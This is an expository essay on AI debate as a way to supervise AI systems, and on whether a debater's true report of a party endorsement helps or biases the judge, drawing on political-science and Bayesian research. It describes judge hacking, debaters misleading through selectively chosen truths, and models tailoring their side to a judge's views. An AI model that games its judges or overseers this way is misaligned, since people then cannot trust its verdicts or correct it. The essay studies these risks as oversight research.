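# Party Endorsements in AI Debate: Useful Evidence or Biasing Cue

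## AI debate, its judges and the role of party endorsements

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Researchers study debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Most experiments use questions with a known answer, such as what happened in a short story or the solution to a mathematics problem. Debate could also be used for political questions, where a debater can truthfully say that a party supports or opposes the proposal under discussion. Political scientists have long disagreed about how such statements affect people. Some hold that the statements help busy people judge nearly as well as informed people, while others hold that people rely on them instead of judging the proposal themselves.

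### Why researchers proposed debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a limit on human feedback. Developers teach AI systems what people want partly by having people demonstrate tasks or rate attempts at them. Ratings work for more tasks than demonstrations do, since a person who could never make a robot do a backflip can still recognise a good one. However, some answers contain flaws too subtle for a rater to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and someone would then have to point that out. The paper proposes letting two systems continue this exchange until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a human to settle.

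Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then rules on one narrow point about passports. A complete comparison would cover a great many points, but a debate follows only one line of argument. That line is evidence about the rest because each debater picks the objection it most expects to win with.

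AI debate rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues (2018) treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, restate it as the claim that true arguments are easier to defend than false ones, because each debater has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. If that is right, honesty wins more often than dishonesty, and systems trained to win will learn to be honest. The 2018 paper also proves that, under perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can decide questions far harder than any it could check alone. The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

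The assumption concerns lies, but a debater can also mislead with the truth. In the first debate experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a simple image classifier, could not see. Each program claimed a different digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The pixels were always genuine, so the dishonest program could deceive only by choosing which ones to show. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the opposing programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. Competition between the programs helped a great deal here, though the judge had no stake in which digit was correct.

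### The procedure, from question to training signal

In its basic form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states its answer. In the original design they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

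The judge also needs instructions. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuller version, in which human debaters, most of them from a university debate team, argued over a story that the judge had not read. The judge first stated how probable each answer seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns, with at most 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story that the software marked as genuine. These quotations matter because they give the judge something to check the debaters' claims against. If two debaters dispute a coin flip that the judge never sees, the judge has no way to tell who is right.

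After every round the judge revised the probabilities and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability finally given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once with 50% on the correct answer scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and finishes at 80% scores about −0.42. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence, and it puts a price on their time. Under that kind of pressure a statement that takes seven words and seems to settle the matter is worth a lot to a debater.

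Developers use reinforcement learning to turn verdicts into a training signal. A model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker model, which does not change during training, judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25, so over many rounds the model learns whatever habits win votes.

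Those habits outlast the debates, because once training is over a developer can stop after the second step and take the model's answer. A judge's tendency to favor a certain kind of statement therefore does more harm than causing a few wrong verdicts. If judges reliably vote for debaters who mention the right party, training will produce debaters who mention it. Researchers call the general problem judge hacking: winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right.

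Experimenters usually test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, one adviser argues unopposed for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues let the adviser write twice as much per turn as a debater to keep the total amount of argument equal. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a person also deals with one knowledgeable source and cannot tell whether to trust it. Their judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

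### Questions without an answer key

Michael and colleagues could compute those percentages because they knew what happened in the stories. Nobody has an equivalent answer key for whether a legislature should pass a bill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, explain why experimenters avoid politics. People hold strong prior beliefs on polarised topics, but these topics often lack an objective answer against which to score a judge. Yet Kenton and colleagues count subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need supervision by debate. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that if developers had another source of truth for such questions, they would train on it directly. Without one, they cannot measure whether the debate reached the right result.

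Two experiments come closest to politics. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had taken sides, though the claims under debate were still true or false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, instead used moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, which have no agreed correct answer. They first recorded which side each of four models took when asked directly. Then they described to the model a judge with the opposite outlook and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. The result doesn't show how well this tactic works, because the actual judge had instructions to be objective. Still,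 a debater with this tendency would have an obvious use for information about a party's position if it believed the judge supported that party.

Judges bring existing beliefs to political questions, and they tend to rate an argument by how well its conclusion fits those beliefs instead of by its logic, which psychologists call belief bias. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, but they left testing moral questions with a biased judge to later work. Irving and Askell also worry about in-group bias, and suggest that an AI system might learn to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing. They picture debate as an amplifier, so a judge who gives up a bias once somebody exposes it will do better with debate than alone, while a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias may do worse.

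When a debate question has no answer key, a standard from political science could replace it. Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, proposed assessing citizens by whether their votes match their fully informed interests, a standard that most citizens can meet without following politics closely. In debate, the equivalent standard is a judge's *full-information judgment*, the verdict that this judge would reach, with the same values, if they knew all the relevant facts. Let *J*(*v*, *F*) be the verdict of a judge with values *v* who knows the facts *F*, and let *F*\* be all the relevant facts. The judge gets the question right when *J*(*v*, *F*) = *J*(*v*, *F*\*).

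On this definition, two judges with different values can reach opposite verdicts and both be right. The definition is also narrower than reflective equilibrium, the ideal Irving and Askell discuss, which is the answer a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think and no biases. The full-information judgment adds only the facts. Nobody can observe it directly, but an experimenter can approximate it by giving similar judges far more information and comparing their verdicts. Philosophers have objections to any standard of this type, but without one it is hard to say what it would mean for a true statement to mislead a judge.

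### Party cues and party endorsements

Political scientists use *party cue* for any message that links a person or a proposal to a party. John Bullock, who has reviewed the research, separates two kinds. One tells people a person's affiliation, for example that a candidate is a Democrat, and the other tells them where a party stands on an issue. A *party endorsement* is a cue of the second kind, stating that a party, or its elected members, supports or opposes a particular proposal. People can use this easily obtained information as a shortcut, or heuristic, in place of detailed knowledge. Tappin and McKay (2026) observe in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* that the influence of cues on opinion varies dramatically from one context to another.

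In an invented example, a legislature with two main parties, the Harbour Party and the Orchard Party, is considering a water-pricing bill. Households now pay a flat monthly fee. The bill would instead charge them a low price per cubic metre for the first ten cubic metres a month and three times that price for anything above. The extra revenue would go towards repairing leaky pipes. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue for and against passing the bill. The judge, Mara, usually votes Harbour. She wants poor households to have low water bills and the reservoir to last through dry summers. She has twenty minutes and has not read the bill. In its second turn, Alice writes, "The Harbour Party backs this bill." This is true. The party has announced its support, and its members voted for the bill in committee.

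Mara's full-information judgment depends on facts she does not have: how many poor households are large enough to use more than ten cubic metres, how much people cut back when water costs more, and whether the bill requires the utility to spend the money on pipes. If she knew all this, she might support the bill or oppose it.

Alice could instead have argued that the higher price will cut garden watering in August. That argument gives a reason based on the bill's policy content, meaning its provisions and their direct consequences. Bob can attack it, perhaps with figures from a town where a similar price changed nothing. The endorsement gives Mara no such reason. Bob also cannot honestly deny the endorsement, and can only dispute what follows from it.

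Alice might also have quoted the engineer who runs the reservoir and expects the bill to prevent shortages. Mara would still be relying on someone else's conclusion, but on a question of fact that the engineer is trained to answer. When a party decides to back a bill, it combines forecasts with values and often with bargaining or electoral calculation, and Mara cannot tell from the announcement how much each mattered. If she has reason to trust the party, it is mostly that the party tends to want what she wants.

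"No loyal Harbour voter would oppose this" contains no information about the bill and appeals only to Mara's sense of belonging to the party. The endorsement, by contrast, reports an event that anybody can look up in the committee's records. An Orchard voter could learn from the same report and perhaps draw the opposite conclusion. A debater can blur this distinction by writing "our party" instead of "the Harbour Party".

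Irving and colleagues' proposed instruction would have Mara reward the most useful true thing that either debater said. Alice's sentence is true, so the disagreement is about whether it is useful. On one reading, it tells Mara in a few words what people with values close to hers concluded after studying a bill she has no time to study, which brings her closer to the verdict she would reach with full information. On the other, it gives her a reason to stop weighing the bill at all, and she would have sided with Alice just as readily if the bill's provisions had been reversed.

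## The case for endorsements as rational shortcuts

The argument that Alice's sentence helps Mara runs in four steps.

1. Finding out what the water bill would do takes more time and effort than Mara can spare.
2. The Harbour Party knows more about the bill than she does.
3. She knows how the party's aims relate to her own.
4. So if she follows the party's position, she will usually reach her full-information judgment.

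Mara does not have to share the party's aims for this to work, since an Orchard voter can use the same announcement. A voter only has to know how their own aims relate to the party's, and that relation has to be fairly stable.

### From Downs to Lupia

Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that a sensible voter stays mostly uninformed. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains almost nothing from evenings spent studying policy, and may leave part of the analysis to somebody who knows more and has similar goals. Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue explain in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* (2023) that a voter can also use a candidate's party to infer the candidate's positions without reading speeches and news reports. Downs's reasoning only partly applies to a debate judge like Mara. Her time is short too, but her verdict settles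 the debate, so she has more reason than a voter to get it right.

Samuel Popkin's *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) focuses more on what voters do know. People learn about prices from shopping and about interest rates from their mortgages, and they can use this knowledge in politics without extra effort. Popkin argued that voters combine it with shortcuts picked up during campaigns to choose sensibly between candidates, which he called low-information rationality. The phrase became so popular that Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, complained that it had become a catch-all that let researchers assume shortcuts work and move on to other problems.

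In his dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Arthur Lupia (1991) built a mathematical model of a public vote between a proposal and the status quo to find out when endorsements work as shortcuts. In the model, the result matches what a majority would want with full information only when voters have enough chances to take cues from credible participants. Without such cues, even perfectly rational voters can bring about the outcome they like least.

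### Five insurance initiatives in California

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing ballot initiatives about car insurance. Premiums were high and rising fast, and the legislature was deadlocked. The Los Angeles Times, in *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*, put total campaign spending at more than $81 million, over three-quarters of it on the insurance industry's side. The industry gave some of its money to groups that looked like consumer organisations, so voters had to follow the campaign fairly closely to learn what the insurers wanted. Neither major party had backed any of the five initiatives.

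For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Los Angeles voters as they left the polls. He asked which of the five initiatives would introduce each of four policies: no-fault insurance, good-driver discounts, limits on lawyers' share of payouts, and a ban on redlining, which means treating customers worse because of the neighbourhood they live in. Voters could score one point for each combination of policy and initiative, and those who scored at least ten out of twenty counted as knowledgeable. Lupia also recorded whether each voter knew the insurance industry's position.

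Low scorers who knew the insurers' position voted almost exactly like high scorers who knew it, with a gap of at most 2.4 percentage points on any initiative. Low scorers who did not know the position differed much more from those high scorers, by 49 points on Proposition 103. Lupia concluded that a widely available shortcut had let badly informed voters imitate well-informed ones.

A reanalysis of the same data, written for the article's twenty-fifth anniversary, found that Lupia's quiz scoring treated a blank as a "no", which was the right answer to thirteen of the twenty items. A voter who left the whole quiz blank would have scored thirteen and joined the knowledgeable group, while one who admitted to not knowing would have scored nothing. Only about 3% of the voters analysed left any question blank, but guessing was a bigger problem. In a simulation, 56% of people who guessed plausibly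 qualified as knowledgeable, compared with 71% of the real voters. The reanalysis instead gave a point for each correct "yes" and subtracted one for each wrong "yes". The table shows how far each group's votes were, in percentage points, from those of voters who scored high and knew the insurers' position.

| Scoring | Group | Prop. 100 | Prop. 101 | Prop. 103 | Prop. 104 | Prop. 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
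| Original | Low score, knew insurers' position | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Original | High score, did not know it | 20.0 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 26.4 |
| Original | Low score, did not know it | 27.8 | 7.7 | 49.4 | 17.8 | 34.8 |
| Revised | Low score, knew insurers' position | 8.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Revised | High score, did not know it | 22.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 29.2 |
| Revised | Low score, did not know it | 31.5 | 11.1 | 35.8 | 17.8 | 35.2 |

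The near-perfect match disappears under the revised scoring, but low scorers who knew the insurers' position are still the closest group on all five initiatives. With a stricter threshold for high knowledge, the pattern holds on every initiative except Proposition 103.

The high scorers who did not know the insurers' position pose a more serious problem for Lupia's conclusion. If a high score meant that a voter was fully informed, these voters should have matched the comparison group without any help from the insurers. On Propositions 100 and 106, their votes differed from that group's by twenty points or more. The two groups that voted alike both knew what the industry wanted, and they may have voted alike because both relied on that knowledge. The quiz also tested only whether voters could match provisions to initiatives, so a voter could answer every question correctly without knowing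 which initiative would lower premiums. The poll is therefore good evidence that voters who knew the insurers' position voted very differently from those who did not, but much weaker evidence that this knowledge led them to vote as they would have if fully informed.

### What a listener has to know about a speaker

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out a general theory of when people can learn from others. In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), a set of slides based on the book, Lupia calls a voter competent if she would have made the same choice with different or better information. This is close to the standard of the full-information judgment.

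In their basic model, a speaker tells a voter that one option is "better" or "worse" than another, and is free to lie. The voter is unsure which option would serve her better. She also does not know whether the speaker wants the outcome that is good for her, or whether the speaker knows which outcome that is. Let *c* be the probability she gives to common interests and *k* the probability she gives to the speaker's being informed. An informed speaker with common interests tells her the truth, and an informed speaker with opposed interests lies. Suppose, to keep things simple, that she has no idea at the start which option is better, and that an uninformed speaker's advice is right half the time. The advice she hears is then right with probability

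*kc* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 1/2 + *k*(*c* − 1/2).

The chance that the advice is right is above one half only if *k* is greater than zero and *c* is greater than one half. Lupia proves that both conditions are also necessary in the full model, where the voter may already lean one way. If Mara thinks a speaker is 80% likely to be informed and 90% likely to share her interests, she should expect the advice to be right 82% of the time. If she thinks shared interests are no more likely than opposed ones, the advice is no use to her, however well informed the speaker is.

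Both numbers describe what the voter believes, and whether a speaker persuades her depends on those beliefs. A speaker she trusts by mistake will persuade her just as easily as one who deserves her trust, so she needs correct beliefs to choose well.

When a listener has no reason to assume that she and a speaker share interests, three outside forces can take the place of common interests. *Verification* gives her some chance of learning the truth whatever the speaker says. *Penalties for lying* give the speaker a reason not to lie. *Costly effort* means the speaker has to give something up to make the statement, which suggests that the outcome matters to the speaker. *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom* (Burnett and McCubbins, 2013) uses perjury to illustrate penalties. A witness may care nothing for the people who hear the testimony, but the threat of punishment gives those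 people a reason to believe it.

Costly effort also helps explain how voters could learn from insurers they distrusted. In the basic model, a voter cannot just do the opposite of what a hostile speaker advises, because the speaker would anticipate this and reverse the advice. But the insurers had spent tens of millions of dollars on campaigns, and they were very unlikely to spend that much to defeat an initiative they secretly wanted. A voter who learned where the money came from could infer that the industry's position was sincere, and vote the other way if she thought its interests conflicted with hers.

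Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory by paying people a dollar for every coin toss they predicted correctly. Before each prediction, an adviser said "heads" or "tails". Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether the adviser earned money from right or wrong predictions. Some trials added a penalty for lying, a charge for speaking or a chance of verification. Lupia reports that people chose competently in a range of these settings despite knowing few details.

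They also ran a survey experiment with 1,464 people, some of whom heard that a talk-show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. The host's view most influenced people who thought he knew the subject and who usually agreed with him. Lupia argues that a shared ideology matters because it leads people to expect agreement and knowledge. If he is right, a party's name should influence a judge for the same reasons, and should lose that influence when the judge learns that the party did not study the bill or had different goals for it than the judge does.

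### The party and the debater as separate speakers

When Mara reads Alice's sentence, she hears from both the party, which recommends the bill, and Alice, who reports that recommendation. The conditions apply to each speaker separately, with different results.

Alice is well informed, because it can read the committee's records, but it may not have common interests with Mara. If Alice has been assigned to argue for the bill, it will recommend passing it whether or not the bill is good for Mara. Its recommendation is therefore uninformative by itself, as in the formula when *c* is one half. Mara's reasons to believe the factual report have to come from outside forces. Verification works well here, provided that Mara or Bob can look at the records during the debate. The marked quotations in Michael and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose for short stories. Alice also faces a penalty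 for lying, since a judge who catches a false report can award the win to Bob, but the penalty is a weak deterrent if Alice is unlikely to be caught. The effort of making the report adds almost no assurance, because it takes only a few words of Alice's turn and Alice would use them on any endorsement that might win votes.

The difficulties are almost reversed with the party. The committee's records confirm that Harbour supports the bill, but nobody can look up whether passing it would serve Mara, so she has to rely mainly on the party's knowledge and their shared interests. Its members sat through the committee's hearings, and she usually votes for them, so the party may well be informed and share her interests. Voters could punish the party if poor households' bills went up, which gives her a little more reason to trust it, but many of them would never trace the increase to this vote. Harbour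 also gives up little by announcing its support. If it had backed the bill against its donors' wishes, Mara would have a stronger reason to think that its members believed in the bill.

A judge can easily confuse the debater's reliability with the party's. Mara checks the records, finds that Alice told the truth about the endorsement, and becomes more willing to accept Alice's side. But the check only confirmed that the party supports the bill, so it should not change Mara's confidence in the party's judgment.

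### Is policy content too costly to learn?

The first step of the argument looks weaker in a debate than in an election. Mara has two AI systems explaining the bill to her, and Alice could have made the point about garden watering in a sentence. In Lau and Redlawsk's experiments with a computer-simulated presidential campaign, people relied much more on shortcuts when information about the candidates scrolled past than when it stayed in a fixed grid. A written debate is more like the grid, since Mara can go back and reread it.

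However, checking a claim can take much longer than reading it. Bob may cite a town where a similar price changed nothing, and Mara has no quick way to find out whether that town resembles hers. Professional legislators have the same trouble. Lupia points out that they face hundreds or thousands of bills, leave the fact-finding to committees and civil servants, and rely on shortcuts themselves for most bills.

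That defence creates a problem for the claim that the party knows more than Mara. If most Harbour members relied on shortcuts too, the party's position may rest on the work of a few committee members or on a briefing from a lobby group. The usual reply is that the shortcuts eventually lead back to somebody who did study the bill. The formula partly supports this reply, since advice has value whenever *k* is above zero, but that value shrinks in proportion to *k*. Mara would benefit from knowing who in the party examined the bill, and a debater could tell her.

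### Does the judge know how the party's aims relate to hers?

The evidence against the step about aims comes largely from the same simulated campaigns. Across four experiments, 657 adults read about invented candidates and then voted. Headings moved down the screen, and clicking on one opened an item such as a candidate's stand on defence or an endorsement by one of fourteen interest groups. Lau and Redlawsk had recorded everyone's political views beforehand, and the computer tracked what each person read. They used both records to calculate which candidate best fitted each person's views on the matters that person had treated as important, and counted a vote for that candidate as correct.

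Politically sophisticated people who relied heavily on party, ideology and endorsements were 20% more likely to vote correctly than sophisticated people who did not. Less sophisticated people who relied heavily on them were almost 21% less likely to vote correctly. Lau and Redlawsk argue that a label means more to people who know what usually goes with it. The finding does not isolate endorsements, because the measure combined them with party and ideology labels. Participants also chose how much to use shortcuts, so heavy users may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that shortcuts make up for a lack of knowledge, since the people who lacked knowledge did worse with them.

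An AI judge that has read a great deal about the parties might resemble the sophisticated voters, but party labels did not always help these voters. In one experiment, relying on party labels raised their chance of a correct vote from 55% to 81% when the opposing candidate was typical of the party. When the opposing candidate was atypical, with a mixture of very liberal and very conservative positions, it lowered their chance from 77% to 58%.

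Logan Dancey and Geoffrey Sheagley found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *Heuristics Behaving Badly* (2013). They compared what Americans believed about their senators' positions on seven prominent votes with how the senators had voted. People interested in politics were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with the party but also the most likely to be wrong when a senator broke with it, apparently because they assumed the senator had taken the party's usual position. There is some evidence that people adjust for this. Bergan and colleagues describe research by David Fortunato and Randolph Stevenson in which people applied party labels more readily to loyal legislators than to mavericks.

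Alice tells Mara the party's actual position on this bill, so Mara doesn't have to guess it and can't make the error Dancey and Sheagley describe. But Alice doesn't tell her the party's reasons. Lau and Redlawsk warn that endorsements mislead when the reason behind them differs from the one the voter expects. Mara votes Harbour because the party usually looks after poor households. If it backs the water bill mainly to please a company that repairs pipes, its record is a poor guide to this bill, and judges who know that record well may be the most confident in the wrong conclusion.

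### Which cues predict well?

Some defenders of shortcuts reply that a cue doesn't have to work everywhere. On this view, known as *ecological rationality*, people should judge a rule of thumb by how well it suits the setting where they use it. According to Bergan and colleagues, the rule must use easily available information, produce accurate judgments over many cases, and be simple to apply. If one cue predicts better than all the others combined, the best strategy is to follow it and ignore the rest.

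One study asked 408 people recruited online and 72 state legislators to predict how six members of the US House of Representatives had voted on five bills. Everyone saw each member's party, and some also saw details such as gender, religion and military service. Four of the bills had divided the parties and one had broad support, so someone who assumed that members followed their party on the four and supported the fifth could expect to get 29.5 of the 30 predictions right. The legislators got 95% right when they saw only the party label, but 80% when they also saw six irrelevant details. The people recruited online got only 60% right overall, and those who paid close attention to politics did barely better.

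The experiment suggests that ordinary people use party labels too little, at least for this task. It also shows that a simple cue can be hard to use, since knowing that a member is a Republican helps little unless one also knows which bills Republicans supported. A debater who reports an endorsement supplies that information, so Mara's task is easier than the one the public failed.

But the experiment measured how well a party label predicts *legislators' votes*, while Mara needs to know how well the party's position predicts the judgment she would reach with full information. The label could predict votes almost perfectly even if the party's position predicted her judgment poorly, because legislators who always vote with their party are predictable even when the party is wrong.

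### Do people who know the endorsement choose better?

Lupia's poll could not establish the last step of the argument, and Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tried to test it more directly in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. They interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. They first asked whether voters favoured a substantial increase in renewable energy even if electricity cost more. Later in the interview they asked how people had voted, tested their knowledge of two facts about the proposition, and asked whether they knew that gas and electric companies opposed it.

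About a quarter of the voters voted against their stated preference. Knowing the companies' position made no detectable difference to how often this happened, and neither did knowing the facts. So voters who knew the endorsement did as well as those who knew the facts, as Lupia would have predicted, but so did voters who knew neither.

The result is a reason for caution about endorsements, but it does not strongly refute the case for them. Only 2.4% of the voters answered all three knowledge questions correctly, and some groups were so small that the study could have missed a useful benefit. Some voters may also have used an endorsement and then forgotten it. The test counts a vote as mistaken whenever it conflicts with a general preference, but a supporter of renewable energy could have had good reasons to reject this measure. Among voters who favoured more renewable energy, 36% voted no,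 and Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have understood the proposal better than its supporters did.

Burnett and McCubbins later examined three more ballot measures in North Carolina and California, this time including endorsements by politicians and by the California Republican Party. Endorsements significantly affected votes in seven of fifteen tests. They note that many scholars who cited Lupia's findings left out the conditions he had attached to them. Where an endorsement did matter, it could change the probability of voting a certain way by as much as 50%. This is evidence that endorsements can influence voters, but trusting the wrong endorser can change a vote just as much.

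## How much an endorsement should move a judge

Mara can work out how far Alice's sentence should move her if she can estimate how often the Harbour Party backs good bills and how often it backs poor ones. A bill is *good* if Mara would favour it with full information, and *poor* if she would not. If Harbour backs 80% of good bills and 40% of poor ones, its endorsement is twice as likely for a good bill as for a poor one, so the endorsement's *likelihood ratio* is 2.

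Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates the rule with a medical test. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. After a positive result, the odds of sickness are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

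If Mara gives the water bill a 50% chance of being good before she reads Alice's sentence, her odds are 1 to 1. Afterwards they are 2 to 1, or 67%. If she had started at 20%, she should have ended at 33%, and if at 90%, at 95%.

If Harbour had declined to back the bill, that would also have been evidence. Harbour fails to back 20% of good bills and 60% of poor ones, a ratio of one third, so Mara's estimate that the bill was good should then have dropped from 50% to 25%. Before she knew the party's position, her estimate had a 60% chance of rising to 67% and a 40% chance of falling to 25%, which averages to the 50% she started with. The blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, which discusses car advertisements, argues that people should expect any piece of information to change their estimates by zero on average. A judge who gains confidence in a bill whenever her party backs it, but loses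 none when the party doesn't, is giving endorsements too much weight.

Lupia's simplified model assumed that a speaker was equally likely to be right whichever option was better, so the speaker's accuracy was enough to calculate the likelihood ratio. Advice that is right 82% of the time has a ratio of 82/18, or about 4.6. Parties are rarely equally accurate on good and poor bills. In this example, Harbour judges 80% of good bills correctly but only 60% of poor ones, so Mara needs both percentages to calculate the ratio.

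### Why a biased source can be more informative

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a decision maker who wants only the best outcome and has to rely on imperfect advice. He showed that she should sometimes practise selective exposure, listening to sources that share her leaning, even when neutral advice is just as easy to get.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Mara is 80% confident that the bill is good and will side with whichever answer she thinks more probable. A neutral adviser judges 75% of good bills and 75% of poor bills correctly. If this adviser opposes the bill, her odds that it is good fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or 57%. She still sides with the bill, so the neutral adviser cannot change her verdict. Another adviser likes bills of this type and backs 95% of the good ones and 60% of the poor ones. This adviser is eight times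 as likely to oppose a poor bill as a good one, so opposition would lower Mara's confidence to 33% and change her verdict. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harmful consequences.

Bias also has a drawback, which is clearer in a model that Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's. A project is worth *p* + *ε* to a policy maker and *a* + *ε* to her adviser, where *p* and *a* are their leanings, which both know, and *ε* is an uncertain effect that only the adviser can see. Suppose *ε* is equally likely to take any value between −10 and 10, *p* is 2 and *a* is 8. The policy maker gains from the project if *ε* is above −2, which has a probability of 60%. The adviser recommends it whenever *ε* is above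 −8. A "yes" therefore raises her confidence only from 60% to 67%, while a "no" makes her certain that she would lose. Bias makes one of the two possible answers more informative and the other less so. If the adviser's leaning were above 10, the answer would always be "yes" and she would learn nothing from it. The best adviser has the same leaning as she does, because he always recommends what she would choose herself if she could see *ε*.

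This matters for party endorsements because parties rarely oppose their own bills. Suppose the water bill comes from Harbour, which backs 95% of its own good bills and 85% of its poor ones. The rival Orchard Party backs 30% of Harbour's good bills and 5% of the poor ones.

| What Mara learns | Probability if the bill is good | Probability if it is poor | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
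| Harbour backs it | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Harbour does not back it | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Orchard backs it | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Orchard does not back it | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

On these figures, Alice's sentence about Harbour should barely change Mara's view, even though Harbour is the party she trusts. Support from Orchard should change it a lot.

Newspaper readers seem to make a similar allowance. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections. In their model, a newspaper receives imperfect information about which candidate is more able, and endorses the Democrat if that information passes a threshold that depends on the newspaper's politics. They estimated each newspaper's threshold from its owner and its readers' preferences, then used daily surveys covering 32,014 people to compare readers'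 voting intentions before and after the endorsements. The New York Times had a 90% predicted chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, and they estimate that its endorsement won over less than 1% of its readers. The Denver Post had only a 35% predicted chance of endorsing Gore, according to Brown University (2011), but it did endorse him and won over about 3%.

Knight and Chiang separated the effect of an endorsement's credibility from the effect of an endorsement being made at all, and only credibility had a detectable effect. The finding became weaker when they allowed support for the candidates to follow a different trend at each newspaper. It also concerns candidates' general ability, which Knight and Chiang assumed all voters value, whereas Mara and an Orchard voter may want different things from a water bill.

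That difference could reverse the meaning of Orchard's support. Orchard may have supported the bill only after Harbour dropped the low price that protected poor households. If Orchard backs 10% of the Harbour bills that Mara would favour and 30% of those she would not, its endorsement should lower her estimate of the chance that she would favour this bill from 50% to 25%. Theories of negative partisanship, which emphasise hostility to the other party, predict that people will read support from opponents as a sign that their own side has compromised its values.

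*Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024) compared this prediction with that of biased-information models, in which unexpected support from the other party indicates a better policy. Survey experiments with representative samples favoured the quality explanation. They are evidence of how people interpret cross-party support, but they don't establish whether bills with that support are better. Mara would still want to know what Orchard received in return for its votes.

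### Five endorsements or one

Alice might add that five Harbour legislators spoke for the bill. Suppose each legislator's support, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the five decided independently, Mara can multiply the ratios to get odds of 32 to 1, which takes her from 50% to 97%. If four of them followed the fifth, she has learned only one legislator's opinion and should move only to 67%.

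The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows where the extra weight disappears. Let *X* be the first legislator's support, *Y* the second's, and *G* the claim that the bill is good. The likelihood ratio for both together is

[P(*X* | *G*) / P(*X* | not *G*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *G*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *G*)].

The vertical bar means "given". If the second legislator always copies the first, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1. A legislator who follows the leader on 80% of bills, whether they are good or poor, gives 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Followers' endorsements add evidence only if followers are more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right.

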